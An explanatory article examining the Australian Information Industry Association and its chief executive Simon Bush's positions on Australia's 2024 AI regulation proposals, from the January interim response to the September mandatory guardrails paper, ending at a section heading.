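# Simon Bush, the AIIA and Australia's January 2024 interim response on AI regulation

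## What the government proposed in January 2024, and who Simon Bush and the AIIA are

On 17 January 2024 Australia's federal government set out how it might regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The central promise in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) was to consider mandatory guardrails, meaning legally binding duties on organisations that develop or deploy AI in "high-risk" settings. Most other uses of AI would continue largely unimpeded. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) represents technology companies, and Simon Bush was its chief executive at the time. iStart's *A/NZ face off with responsible AI* reported that the AIIA welcomed the aim of aligning Australian rules with international frameworks.

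### The AIIA and Simon Bush

Bill Wells, managing director of the computer maker Sperry Univac, founded the AIIA in 1978 as the Australian Computer Equipment Suppliers' Association. According to the AIIA's own history, he believed the computing industry needed to form common views on matters of shared interest. The association became a company in 1981, when it had 21 members, and took its present name in 1985.

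The AIIA's members range from multinationals to start-ups, and include universities and government agencies. In a submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, the AIIA named Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle among them, along with the telecommunications companies Telstra and Optus. By its own count, though, 87% of its members are small and medium Australian businesses. Google and Microsoft build large AI models and sell them worldwide, while a small Australian software firm is more likely to build a product on another company's model. A law that gave developers and deployers different duties would therefore affect these members differently.

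The AIIA is a "peak body", the Australian term for an association that represents a whole sector to government. InnovationAus, a technology news outlet, called it "vendor-led", meaning that companies selling technology run it. In one submission, the AIIA claimed to represent around 90% of the more than one million people working in the technology sector. That figure probably refers to the combined workforce of member companies, since the AIIA's members are companies and other organisations. Members told the association that the two services they care about most are advocacy and help in finding business.

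Bush joined the AIIA in September 2019 as general manager of policy and advocacy. ChannelNews' *Oz Digital Advocacy Body Shuffle Management* described the job, based in Canberra, as developing the association's policy through research and preparing its submissions to government. Bush had previously been chief executive of the Australian Home Entertainment Distributors Association, corporate affairs director at the consultancy Accenture and, in the 1990s, a senior policy adviser to a federal cabinet minister. InnovationAus credited Bush with influence over the AIIA's policy, including its call for a minister for the digital economy. Bush succeeded Ron Gauci as chief executive on 16 September 2022, sixteen months before the interim response came out.

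### The 2023 consultation

The government had opened its consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper. The minister for industry and science, Ed Husic, in *Safe and responsible AI*, presented it as a survey of existing rules in Australia and overseas that would identify possible gaps. The paper favoured a risk-based approach, under which the duties on a company grow with the harm its AI could do. It sorted uses into three tiers, which Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023) summarised along these lines:

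| Tier | Impacts | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, automated business processes | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit assessments for loans, generative AI in education and employment, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Comprehensive self-assessment, meaningful human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
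| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The most onerous duties, including external audits |

The tier depends on the use as well as the technology. A chatbot that directs customers to the right service desk is in the low tier. Sidley, a law firm, noted that a similar chatbot could be high-risk in a medical setting if its process led to discrimination against vulnerable people.

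Submissions were due to close on 26 July, but the consultation ran until 4 August. It drew 510 submissions, 447 of them public, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a later Senate inquiry report. About a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity, the largest group. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which ran the consultation, also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

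Almost everyone who made a submission called on the government to address the harms of AI, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. They disagreed about what form the law should take. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, by amending them or issuing guidance on how they apply to AI. Consumer and academic groups were more likely to ask for new laws or a dedicated AI Act like those the European Union (EU), Canada and South Korea were pursuing. Amendments would mostly reach a company through regulators and statutes it already deals with, while an AI Act could put a single set of duties on businesses in every sector.

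The risk-based approach had general support, but some submissions raised doubts that persisted after the consultation. They warned that companies assessing their own systems may underrate the risk, and that broad categories miss dangers that arise only in a particular context. They also said that general-purpose models fit the scheme badly, because models with so many uses have risks that are hard to predict. There was no agreement on what "high-risk" meant.

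### Why the government found existing laws insufficient

Australian businesses that build or use AI already had to comply with economy-wide laws on privacy, online safety, corporations, intellectual property and anti-discrimination, and sectors such as medical devices, airline safety and financial services had their own rules. In its interim response, the government accepted that many uses of AI, such as automating internal business processes, needed no further regulation.

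The Australian Government concluded that existing law "likely" did not do enough to prevent AI-related harm, because much of it applies after somebody has been harmed. AI systems work at such speed and scale that they can make a great many decisions before anyone notices a fault, and some of the resulting harm cannot be undone. The government was therefore interested in ex-ante regulation, meaning rules that apply while a company is still designing and testing a system. It added that remedies for harm that has already occurred also needed more work.

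Submissions had also identified at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarification. For instance, it was unclear whether a person who makes a deepfake with AI could be liable under consumer law for misleading and deceptive conduct, or how copyright law applied to creative work in training data. The government left many of these questions to reviews of privacy, online safety and other laws that were already under way.

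The case for regulation was also economic. In *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic told reporters on the day of the release that low trust in AI had become "a handbrake" on its uptake, and that smaller businesses tended to use it less than larger ones. On this view, well-understood rules would help companies sell AI. Husic pointed to medicines and airlines, two industries that keep innovating under strict regulation.

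### Testing, transparency and accountability

The government proposed guardrails based on three kinds of duty: testing, transparency and accountability. A developer might have to let independent experts test a system before and after its release, and to keep auditing its performance. Transparency could mean telling people when they are dealing with AI, or reporting publicly on the data used to train a model. Accountability could mean that an organisation has to give a named role responsibility for AI safety, or train the staff who develop and deploy its systems. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic also listed "possible forms of certification" under accountability.

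All of these were possibilities for further consultation. They were milder than some of the measures proposed in public submissions, which included licences for high-risk AI development, compulsory human oversight at critical points in a decision, and bans on practices such as social scoring and real-time, wide-scale facial recognition. The government recorded those ideas but left them off its list of examples. When a journalist asked about bans, Husic said he had "a very open mind" and that the government would take advice.

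The government also left open whether the guardrails would come through amendments to existing laws or new legislation specific to AI, so the disagreement between industry groups and their critics continued into 2024. It said that it would look to use binding requirements where they already covered a high-risk setting, which would spare companies some duplication.

### Three ways to define "high-risk"

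Everything turned on which uses would count as high-risk, and the government did not say. It discussed three existing models without choosing between them.

One test, from the government's own discussion paper, was whether impacts were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual". The EU instead listed high-risk uses in its AI Act, on which negotiators had reached political agreement in December 2023. The list included certain critical infrastructure, medical devices, recruitment, access to education, law enforcement and biometric identification. Canada's bill referred to "high-impact" systems and left the definition to later regulations. In the meantime, its companion documents offered principles for deciding which systems qualified, such as how severe the harm to a person's safety or rights could be.

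These models treat software that screens job applicants very differently. The EU list includes recruitment, so the software is high-risk. Under the Canadian principles, the answer depends on how badly the system could damage an applicant's rights. The discussion paper had put generative AI in employment settings in the medium tier. One rejected application is hard to call systemic or perpetual, although a biased tool used by hundreds of employers might qualify. A test based on impact can cover uses that nobody foresaw, but it leaves each company to judge its own case. Companies get more certainty from a list, though it needs revising as new uses appear.

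The government already appeared to be moving towards a broader category than the one in its discussion paper. In *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons read the interim response as suggesting that the guardrails would at least cover AI that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, judges a person's suitability for a job or enables a self-driving vehicle. Husic also used hiring and firing as an example of what worried people. But a company could not have worked out from these examples whether its own product was in scope. In *An intelligent or artificial response*, A&O Shearman called the definition critical and regretted that the government did "not land on a preferred approach".

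### Decisions and open questions

The government made three modest commitments. The National AI Centre, a government body that supports the AI industry, would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard. Businesses had complained that the many existing sets of AI principles were hard to navigate, so the standard would gather them into one practical guide. The industry department would start working with companies to assess the merits of voluntarily labelling and watermarking AI-generated material. It would also set up a temporary expert group, with members from industry, regulation and civil society, to advise on the guardrails.

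Husic said that the definition of high risk would come out of that group's work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, pointed out that the group's remit did not expressly include updates to existing laws, the approach industry groups preferred. Many submissions had asked for a permanent advisory body, but the government said only that it might consider one in future.

The government's wording on the guardrails was inconsistent. In one passage it described its immediate focus as considering "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", but in a later one as considering "whether" they were appropriate. It formally committed to consult on "the case for and the form of" new guardrails. DLA Piper's *AI Regulation in Australia* (2024) described an "intention to implement" mandatory safeguards, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote of consultation on the case for them. The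 second reading is closer to the text and fits the entry in the OECD's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2025), which classes the response as non-binding. Husic himself went further, declaring that "the days of self-regulation are gone" and that mandatory guardrails would be announced that year.

The government also left general-purpose models for later, recognising a need to consider specific obligations for them and for "frontier" models, the most capable systems, which were being developed by companies outside Australia. Because Australian businesses build such models into their own products, it wanted to work with other countries on testing them. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and now undertook to carry out the commitments it made there. These included supporting an international report on the science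 of frontier AI, whose advisory panel included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO.

The international commitments were directly relevant to companies that sell in several countries. The government said Australia had an interest in interoperability, meaning rules similar enough to those abroad that work done to comply in one country counts in another. It promised to consider how to get more Australian experts into the forums that write technical standards. Husic's approach was to "harmonise wherever we can and localise where we should", which left room for Australia to depart from foreign models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer saw reason for some departures because Australia's economic interests might differ from those of the major AI jurisdictions, for example in the balance between developers and users of AI.

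When Husic was asked whether drafting of any legislation had begun, he said the expert group would first outline what form the guardrails would take. He wanted the work done in 2024 but would not name a month for a bill.

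## What the AIIA said in January 2024, and how others responded

The AIIA answered the interim response with a short media release that supported a risk-based framework and offered its members' help, but left most of the detail to the government. The association had spent much of 2023 promoting AI governance with the consulting firm KPMG, and in that work it put more emphasis on what companies should do themselves.

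### The AIIA's position in 2023

The AIIA and KPMG began a joint report, *Navigating AI*, in late 2022 and launched it in March 2023, about two months before the government opened its consultation. It consisted of a guide to adopting AI and a checklist for trustworthy AI. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AIIA publishes navigating AI report*, listed the "need for self-regulation" among the report's subjects. The report recommended that organisations lead in designing and using AI in an informed and transparent way, while governments acted as "an active enabler and adopter" of the technology. Bush wanted to "kickstart the confident adoption of AI across the economy".

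The checklist in KPMG's *Navigating AI* (2023) advised companies to set up a governance framework for AI, make one senior executive responsible for it, keep track of their AI systems, train their staff and routinely audit their algorithms. Ten months later, the government listed auditing, training and designated roles as possible legal duties. The AIIA had therefore already endorsed as good practice several measures that the government was considering making compulsory. The main difference was that companies faced no penalty for ignoring the checklist.

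KPMG and the AIIA then held client events in seven cities, and Bush sat on the Canberra panel with speakers from Microsoft and the CSIRO. According to KPMG's event report, *Navigating AI* (2023), participants recognised a need for regulation, partly because technology firms did not always make information about their systems readily available. KPMG added that the government's posture should not be "predominantly regulatory or policing in nature". It did not attribute either view to Bush. In iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust in and realise the potential*, KPMG partner Dean Grandy said the government should decide whether to regulate AI, coordinate the various parties, invest in AI, or combine all three.

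### Support for a framework, but no definition of "high-risk"

KBI.Media's *AIIA Supports Government’s Risk Based Framework to AI Regulation* reproduces the AIIA's release. The copy is dated 16 January, a day before the government published its response, perhaps because the AIIA sent it out under embargo or because the website uses another time zone.

In the release, the AIIA welcomed the government's approach to a regulatory framework for high-risk settings, and said it wanted the framework to protect the community and raise national productivity. It said it had advocated "strong government-led AI principles", a national AI strategy and industry funding since 2017. Such principles can be non-binding, so this history is weak evidence that the AIIA had long wanted mandatory rules. The release does not use the word "mandatory", although support for a "regulatory framework" implies that some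 duties would be legally binding.

The AIIA looked forward to working with the government as it "defines the high risk use cases and guardrails". It thus expected the government to define high-risk uses, but proposed no test of its own and gave no example. The phrase "use cases" is probably too casual to imply a list like the EU's.

The AIIA also took no position on whether the guardrails should come through amendments or a new Act, or on whether developers of general-purpose models should have their own duties. It had some reason to wait, since Microsoft and a small software firm may disagree on such questions, and a quick response to a government announcement is a poor place to settle them.

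The AIIA's omission of the expert advisory group is harder to explain. In the announcement, Husic had listed the temporary group among three immediate actions and asked it to support the development of options for mandatory guardrails. The AIIA offered to draw on "the vast expertise of our members" but did not mention the group. The omission leaves unclear whether the AIIA wanted its members' advice to reach the government through that group or directly, though it is not a sign of opposition. In September, the AIIA (2024) welcomed a definition that the government had proposed.

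### Avoiding a "regulatory AI island"

The AIIA's most definite request was for Australia to align its AI framework with those of other countries. It welcomed the government's intention to do so "wherever possible", and warned against Australia becoming a "regulatory AI island" that inhibits investment and "two way growth". It noted that much of the investment and technical progress in AI was taking place overseas.

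The argument applies to trade in both directions. An overseas developer that faces unusual obligations in a fairly small market may delay a product or not release it there at all. An Australian company that wants to export has to meet foreign rules anyway, and a different set at home would add to its costs. Firms that sell only in Australia would gain less from alignment, and could have to comply with rules that a foreign government wrote with much larger companies in mind.

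Other business groups had made the same request. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry stressed "harmonisation with international frameworks where possible" in its *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* discussion paper. The government had also said that Australian rules should be interoperable with global processes, so on this point the AIIA was encouraging an existing policy.

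The AIIA did not say which international frameworks Australia should align with, and they differed in how strict they were. The Australian Government had described several in its interim response. The EU was about to require rigorous quality checks on high-risk systems before and after deployment, and to apply separate rules to general-purpose models under a new European AI Office. The United States had issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the federal government. Canada was introducing a voluntary code for advanced generative AI while its AI bill was pending. Alignment could therefore have meant anything from extensive binding duties like the EU's to voluntary commitments like those in Canada's code.

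### The argument from existing laws

The AIIA noted that many existing laws already extend to AI, and named the Copyright Act and the Privacy Act (which the government was updating to cover transparency in decisions made by machine learning). It acknowledged in the same sentence that the government had looked for gaps in current law and that the framework would cover new, high-risk uses. Industry groups often cite existing laws to argue that new legislation is unnecessary, but the AIIA did not make that argument.

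The government did not dispute that existing laws apply to AI, but it was concerned that they likely do not prevent harm before it occurs. The AIIA's observation does not address that concern. KPMG pointed out, for example, that anti-discrimination law could apply if an employer's AI tool for screening job applicants produced biased results. But a rejected applicant would first have to suspect bias, and submissions to the Australian Government had warned that people may have limited ability to understand or question the decisions of a "black box" system. The two Acts that the AIIA chose would help the applicant even less. Copyright law is irrelevant, and privacy law mainly governs how the employer handles applicants' personal information rather than whether the tool treats them fairly.

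The AIIA's own release included the government's argument. It ended with extracts from *Navigating AI*, in one of which the AIIA and KPMG conceded that existing laws might impose liability for harm but "do not proactively ensure that AI solutions are designed and used safely". They also complained that existing regulation was "inherently inflexible" and would continue to impede AI development, especially within government. Both criticisms can be true, because a law that predates AI may fail to require a safety test and still delay a harmless project with rules meant for something else. But anyone who accepts both has a reason to want new preventive duties, provided they are well designed.

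Amendments could add some of those duties. For example, the government had agreed in principle to make private organisations assess the privacy impact of activities with high privacy risks, as its own agencies already had to. This would add a preventive duty to an existing statute, which lends some support to the approach industry groups preferred. But it would not cover systems whose dangers have little to do with personal data, such as software that controls machinery.

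### Bush's two tests, and the request for funding

Bush told the government that industry would judge regulation a success if it built "societal trust in the adoption and use of AI by citizens and businesses" and fostered investment and growth in the Australian AI sector.

Neither test measures whether regulation prevents harm, although the AIIA had named protection of the community as a goal earlier in the release. Trust and safety often go together, but people may trust a hiring tool because nobody has discovered that it discriminates, and a public recall of faulty medical software could reduce trust while making patients safer. The investment test is also hard to apply, because investment in AI depends on many things besides regulation, such as interest rates and the supply of skilled workers. The AIIA set no target or date for either test.

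For the second test, Bush said regulation would need "significant AI industry and skills funding" alongside it. The Australian Government had already allocated $75.7 million to AI in its 2023–24 budget. This included $17 million for centres to help small and medium businesses adopt AI, $21.6 million to expand the National AI Centre, and $34.5 million for graduate programs to train AI specialists. The government had also said it would explore the need for an AI Investment Plan. Bush was evidently asking for more, but he did not name an amount or program. The public money was small compared with private investment in Australian AI, which was $1.9 billion in 2022.

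### The survey behind the trust figures

The AIIA supported its case about trust with two statistics, which it attributed to *Navigating AI*. Only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI, and 71% believed the government should create guardrails. Capital Brief's *Australia is considering mandatory regulation for use of AI* repeated both as the AIIA's findings.

The data came from a University of Queensland study. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, reported its results country by country. The university's researchers led the design and analysis, KPMG staff advised them, and KPMG and the Australian Government contributed funding. According to the University of Queensland's *Most Australians don’t trust AI in the workplace* (2023), the study covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries and pre-dated the release of ChatGPT. The AIIA was therefore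 describing public opinion in January 2024 with answers more than a year old, which people had given before ChatGPT introduced many of them to generative AI.

The first statistic is accurate. It is easy to misread, though, because the other 66% includes people who were unsure as well as people who were unwilling to trust AI. The second does not match the Australian results on regulation, which Gillespie and colleagues reported as follows:

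| What Australians told the researchers | Share |
|---|---|
| AI regulation is necessary | 70% |
| The government or existing regulators should regulate AI | 72% |
| A dedicated AI regulator should regulate AI | 72% |
| Current regulations, laws and safeguards are sufficient to make AI use safe | 35% |
| AI's impact on society is uncertain and unpredictable | 71% |

The AIIA may have copied its 71% from a neighbouring line by mistake, or used the figure for all 17 countries. The change of wording matters more than the difference of one percentage point. The Australians surveyed endorsed "regulation", but the government used "guardrails" for both its voluntary safety standard and binding duties, so someone who supports regulation does not necessarily support guardrails, or the reverse.

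The AIIA, which represents technology companies, left out survey results that were less favourable to them. In the survey, 37% of Australians had little or no confidence in technology companies to develop and govern AI in the public's interest, and 41% had little or no confidence in commercial organisations in general. The University of Queensland said the public expected an independent regulator "rather than reliance on industry governance". The survey is therefore better evidence for regulation than for the self-regulation that the AIIA and KPMG had promoted in March 2023.

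Opinion changed only slightly afterwards. In a follow-up study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI. Melbourne Business School reported from the same research that 77% thought regulation necessary, 30% considered current safeguards adequate, and 83% would be more willing to trust AI systems with assurances in place, such as adherence to international standards. The last figure gives some support to the AIIA's view that trust and international alignment are linked, although people do not always accurately predict what would change their minds.

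### How other groups responded

Like the AIIA, most professional and industry bodies welcomed the interim response. The Australian Academy of Science called it sensible in *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024), and Process Online reported a similar reaction from engineers in *Engineers Australia welcomes the government's AI response* (2024).

The Tech Council, another industry body, took the position closest to the AIIA's. Its chief executive, Kate Pounder, told iTnews (*Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*) that clarity about the government's approach would help businesses plan their investment in AI and give the public confidence. Both bodies tied regulation to trust and investment, but Pounder emphasised certainty within Australia, while the AIIA emphasised consistency with other countries. But without a definition of "high-risk", companies could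 not yet be certain of their obligations.

In *Federal government makes important step in embracing AI* (2024), Josh Griggs, interim chief executive of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), also called for "consistent and co-ordinated" regulation and for support with skills. The ACS, which represents more than 47,000 individual technology professionals, expected AI to change the roles of 75% of Australian workers. Griggs and Bush agreed on the need for training. Unlike the AIIA, the ACS explicitly offered to work with the temporary advisory group, and suggested that the group prioritise a "holistic approach".

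#### Who should decide what is high-risk

Several groups wanted people outside industry to help set the thresholds for risk. Katherine Woodthorpe, president of the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, told iTnews that it was essential to consult consumer advocates "when setting risk thresholds for AI applications". This was more specific than anything the AIIA said about consultation, and it addressed a weakness in relying on companies' expertise. A developer usually knows best how often its system fails, but the people harmed by those failures may disagree about how many are acceptable. Woodthorpe also hoped that Australia could set "a global standard" for responsible AI, which was more ambitious than aligning with others' standards.

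The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (2024) wanted consultation to reach the wider community as well as AI experts and business. It welcomed the government's recognition that existing laws were inadequate, and repeated its call for an AI Commissioner to advise government and regulators independently. The AIIA agreed with the institute on a risk-based approach, but proposed no comparable independent adviser.

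An article in The Conversation criticised the decision to make the advisory group temporary, questioning how organisations would anticipate the risks of new tools once the group had gone and who would decide which areas were high-risk in the meantime. It argued that risk depends on context. Knitting needles, for example, are harmless at home, but airport security may treat them as dangerous. The article suggested borrowing from research on human subjects, where an ethics committee reviews the risks before a study begins. It also recommended including small businesses and social scientists among the advisers. The case for a permanent group is strong if new uses keep appearing, because even a good definition of high risk would need regular revision. The AIIA had asked to help with the initial definition and did not discuss who would maintain it.

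#### Doubts about industry's role and the pace of reform

Niusha Shafiabady, an associate professor of computational intelligence at Charles Sturt University, objected to the government's reliance on industry. In Cyber Daily's *Industry responds to government’s AI consultation interim response* (2024), Shafiabady asked how the government could create mandatory guardrails "through collaboration with industry", and who would verify whether a system was biased. Shafiabady said many self-described AI experts had only learned to use tools from large technology firms. Shafiabady also wanted compulsory watermarking of fake material, and thought the American executive order was better than the Australian approach.

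This criticism applies more to the voluntary safety standard and labelling scheme than to the proposed guardrails, which would bind companies whether or not they acted in good faith. It also applies directly to the AIIA's offer to contribute its members' expertise, since those members would be helping to write rules for their own products. But governments can hardly regulate a technical field without consulting the companies in it, so Shafiabady's question about verification is the more useful part of the objection. Independent testing, which the government had listed as a possible duty, would partly answer that question.

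Dana Mckay, a lecturer in interactive technologies at RMIT University, told iTnews that legislation should serve all of society, "not just those who benefit most from productivity gains" or own the technology. The AIIA had presented productivity as a benefit to the whole nation and did not discuss how the gains would be shared.

The opposition complained about the slow pace. David Coleman, the shadow communications minister, called the interim response "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road" and said it contained no timetable for future outcomes. That was a fair description, although Husic had told reporters the work should finish in 2024. The Human Technology Institute also urged the government to act quickly. The AIIA asked for a "well considered" framework and did not suggest a deadline.

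## How the AIIA's position became specific during 2024

In January the AIIA welcomed a framework for high-risk AI without offering a test for "high-risk". By October it had a test, a list of uses, a preferred form of law and several limits it wanted on the guardrails. It set these out mainly in submissions to a Senate inquiry in May and to the industry department in October. The government published its own detailed proposals in between.

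### The AI Expert Group

Husic announced the temporary AI Expert Group in February 2024, when it had already met once. The group would advise the industry department on "options for mandatory guardrails", according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). The Parliament of Australia recorded that the group was to consider a definition of "high risk", the guardrails, and the legal mechanisms for imposing them.

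The group was due to end on 30 June. Paul Fletcher, the opposition's digital economy spokesman, asked in iTnews' *New AI group established* (2024) how anyone could expect serious policy advice from a body that would close so soon. The government planned to follow it with a permanent advisory body, which it included in its May budget. In October, the Human Technology Institute still described its co-director Ed Santow as a member of the temporary group, so it may have outlasted its original term.

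*New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the group's twelve members. Eight were professors, including Santow, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and the law scholar Kimberlee Weatherall. The others included Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national AI standards committee, and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The department did not describe any of the twelve as representing the AIIA or a technology company.

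In September, however, the AIIA (2024) called itself "an active participant" in the group, without explaining what it had done. It may have briefed the members or attended meetings with them, since the department also drew on "ongoing engagement with industry" when it wrote its proposals. But the AIIA did not have a seat in the group, and its wording could easily lead a reader to think that it did.

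### The May submission

In its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (17 May 2024), the AIIA said that regulation should put rapid adoption and investment first. It complained that "technophobia" was driving the debate. By the AIIA's count, a prominent national broadcaster had published four fear-based stories about AI for every story about its benefits, but the submission did not explain how the stories were classified.

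The AIIA nevertheless supported the testing, transparency and accountability guardrails in principle, provided they referred directly to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and to impact assessments by AI developers. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses their effects on people. It gives only high-level guidance on process, so a company could follow it without having to meet any fixed limit on, for example, a diagnostic tool's error rate.

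The AIIA wanted a narrow scope for high-risk regulation and gave two examples of uses it would cover. One was critical infrastructure, meaning AI that acts as a safety component in water, gas, heating, electricity and essential digital services. The other was recruitment, including the targeting of job advertisements. Both closely follow the wording of the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The AIIA presented them as part of a larger category, but did not mention any of the list's other areas, such as credit, insurance and migration.

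The AIIA preferred the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore as models for adapting Australian law. All three share Australia's common law tradition and, in the AIIA's view, a focus on innovation. This preference made its January request for international alignment much more specific. But the three countries' approaches had little in common except that none included a general AI Act. British regulators were applying shared principles under existing laws, while the American executive order required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Singapore relied on voluntary frameworks and AI Verify, a testing toolkit its government developed with companies including Google and Microsoft, both AIIA members. The British approach began to change in July, when a new government announced that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models.

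### The case against copying the EU AI Act

Much of the May submission was about why the EU's law would not suit Australia. The AIIA returned to the same arguments in October.

The AIIA first objected to the definition of AI. The EU Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Drawing on the law professor Philipp Hacker, the AIIA argued that this describes ordinary software such as Excel's auto-sum function, which has an objective, takes an input and produces a total that may influence a decision.

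The EU had tried to prevent that reading. A recital, or explanatory passage, distinguishes AI from basic data processing by AI's capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling. In May the AIIA acknowledged that the recital was meant to exclude auto-sum, but thought "inference" was still too vague when applied to some rule-based and statistical systems. That is a reasonable concern about borderline cases. In October it told the department that the definition would bring auto-sum under the law "despite clarifications", which is much harder to defend. Even if a spreadsheet met the definition, the EU Act leaves most uses that are neither banned nor high-risk largely unregulated. The Australian government proposed an almost identical definition in September, and the AIIA did not object.

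The other technical objection concerned general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The AIIA argued that computing power is not the same as risk, because models of any size can produce biased or made-up output. It also expected technical progress to make the threshold obsolete.

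The threshold has a narrower purpose than the AIIA's first point suggests. The EU uses it to address harms that the most capable models could spread "at scale across the supply chain", and treats computing power as one sign of capability, alongside test results and the number of users. A smaller model can still be subject to the high-risk rules if, for example, an employer uses it to select staff. Obsolescence is a fairer criticism, although the European Commission can amend the threshold. The AIIA also supported the American executive order, which has its own thresholds. The industry department cited that order when it argued that the computing power used in training "can be a significant predictor of risk".

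The AIIA was also worried about a separate EU reform of product liability. The reform would let courts presume that a product was defective, or had caused the damage, if the company had broken safety rules or if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. The AIIA expected more lawsuits and less innovation. But someone injured by an opaque system may have no realistic way to prove what went wrong, and the department listed problems of proof among the gaps in Australian law. In any case, Australia could pass an AI Act without adopting the EU's liability rules.

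### The September proposals

On 5 September 2024 the industry department published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). To decide whether a use of AI was high-risk, an organisation would consider the risk of adverse effects on:

- (a) an individual's human rights
- (b) an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) an individual's legal position, including through defamation, or something similarly significant
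- (d) groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

Principle (f) was the severity and extent of those effects. The department wanted organisations to consider the principles "as a whole" and asked whether it should add a list of uses.

It treated general-purpose models separately and proposed applying the guardrails to all of them, but invited views on alternatives, such as a smaller set of guardrails or a threshold for technical capability.

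The ten guardrails expanded on testing, transparency and accountability. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with the rules
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models, and monitor systems after deployment
5. make meaningful human oversight possible
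6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge uses or outcomes
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that allow third parties to check compliance
10. carry out conformity assessments, which certify that a system meets the guardrails before it goes on the market

The government offered three ways to make these duties binding. Under Option 1, each agency would write the guardrails into the laws it already administered, so different sectors could have different rules. Option 2 was a framework law containing common definitions and guardrails, which would take effect only when Parliament or regulators amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would enforce it, so it might not reach developers outside their powers. Option 3 was an AI Act that applied across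 the economy, with an independent regulator. It would be the most consistent option, but could duplicate existing duties unless the government drafted it carefully.

### Two replies in four weeks

The AIIA's first reply, the same day, was enthusiastic. Bush urged the government "to move as quickly as possible to enact the mandatory guardrails", and the AIIA wanted them in force before the next federal election, due by May 2025. It welcomed the "clear definition of high-risk settings" and the ten guardrails. It also looked forward to helping "refine and implement" the measures, so it had not committed to every detail.

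The AIIA's second reply, *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), was dated 4 October and also signed by Bush. The AIIA now found the principles "too ambiguous". It could not tell whether a use became high-risk by meeting one principle, several or all of them. If one was enough, it feared that principles (a) and (e) were so broad that they would cover uses with little actual risk. It also said principle (f) did not explain how to measure severity.

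The department's instruction to consider the principles as a whole partly answers the first complaint, since it implies weighing them together. But it does not specify how much weight a company should give each one, or what total makes a use high-risk. The Human Technology Institute, which was much more favourable to regulation than the AIIA, also asked for more certainty. It suggested a matrix of factors grounded in human rights law, with a regulator available to review a company's own assessment. The AIIA's criticism of the drafting was therefore shared outside the industry, though its solution was very different.

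### The October requests

The AIIA proposed a hybrid definition that combined principles with a short, regularly reviewed list of uses. It wanted to emphasise principle (b), on health and safety, so that a system would be high-risk only when it posed "a clear and imminent threat of harm". That test would suit a faulty surgical robot, but it fits poorly with harms that build up slowly or affect people's rights, such as when a credit model rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from one ethnic group. Yet the AIIA also said the list should cover clear risks to "human rights, privacy, or safety". It did not explain whether a use that threatened rights, but not health, could meet the test.

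It agreed to four examples, under the heading "Blacklist":

- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, manipulation and subliminal techniques
- social scoring that unilaterally decides a person's access to services
- predictive policing of individuals based solely on profiling
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools for strictly punitive purposes

These four uses closely resemble practices that the EU bans. The AIIA described them both as "prohibited or restricted" and as examples of high-risk uses. A company may offer a high-risk product once it has met the guardrails, but it may not offer a banned one. If the AIIA wanted all four banned, it had given no example of an ordinary high-risk use. It also wanted a "whitelist" of beneficial uses, beginning with cybersecurity.

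The AIIA opposed treating every general-purpose AI model as high-risk by default. It cited customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications as low-risk uses. These are good examples, but the government was concerned that the same model could also have dangerous uses that its developer had not foreseen. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may lack the information to find those dangers. Since the AIIA had also rejected computing power as a measure of risk, its approach would depend almost entirely on judging each use.

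#### Assessments, audits and data

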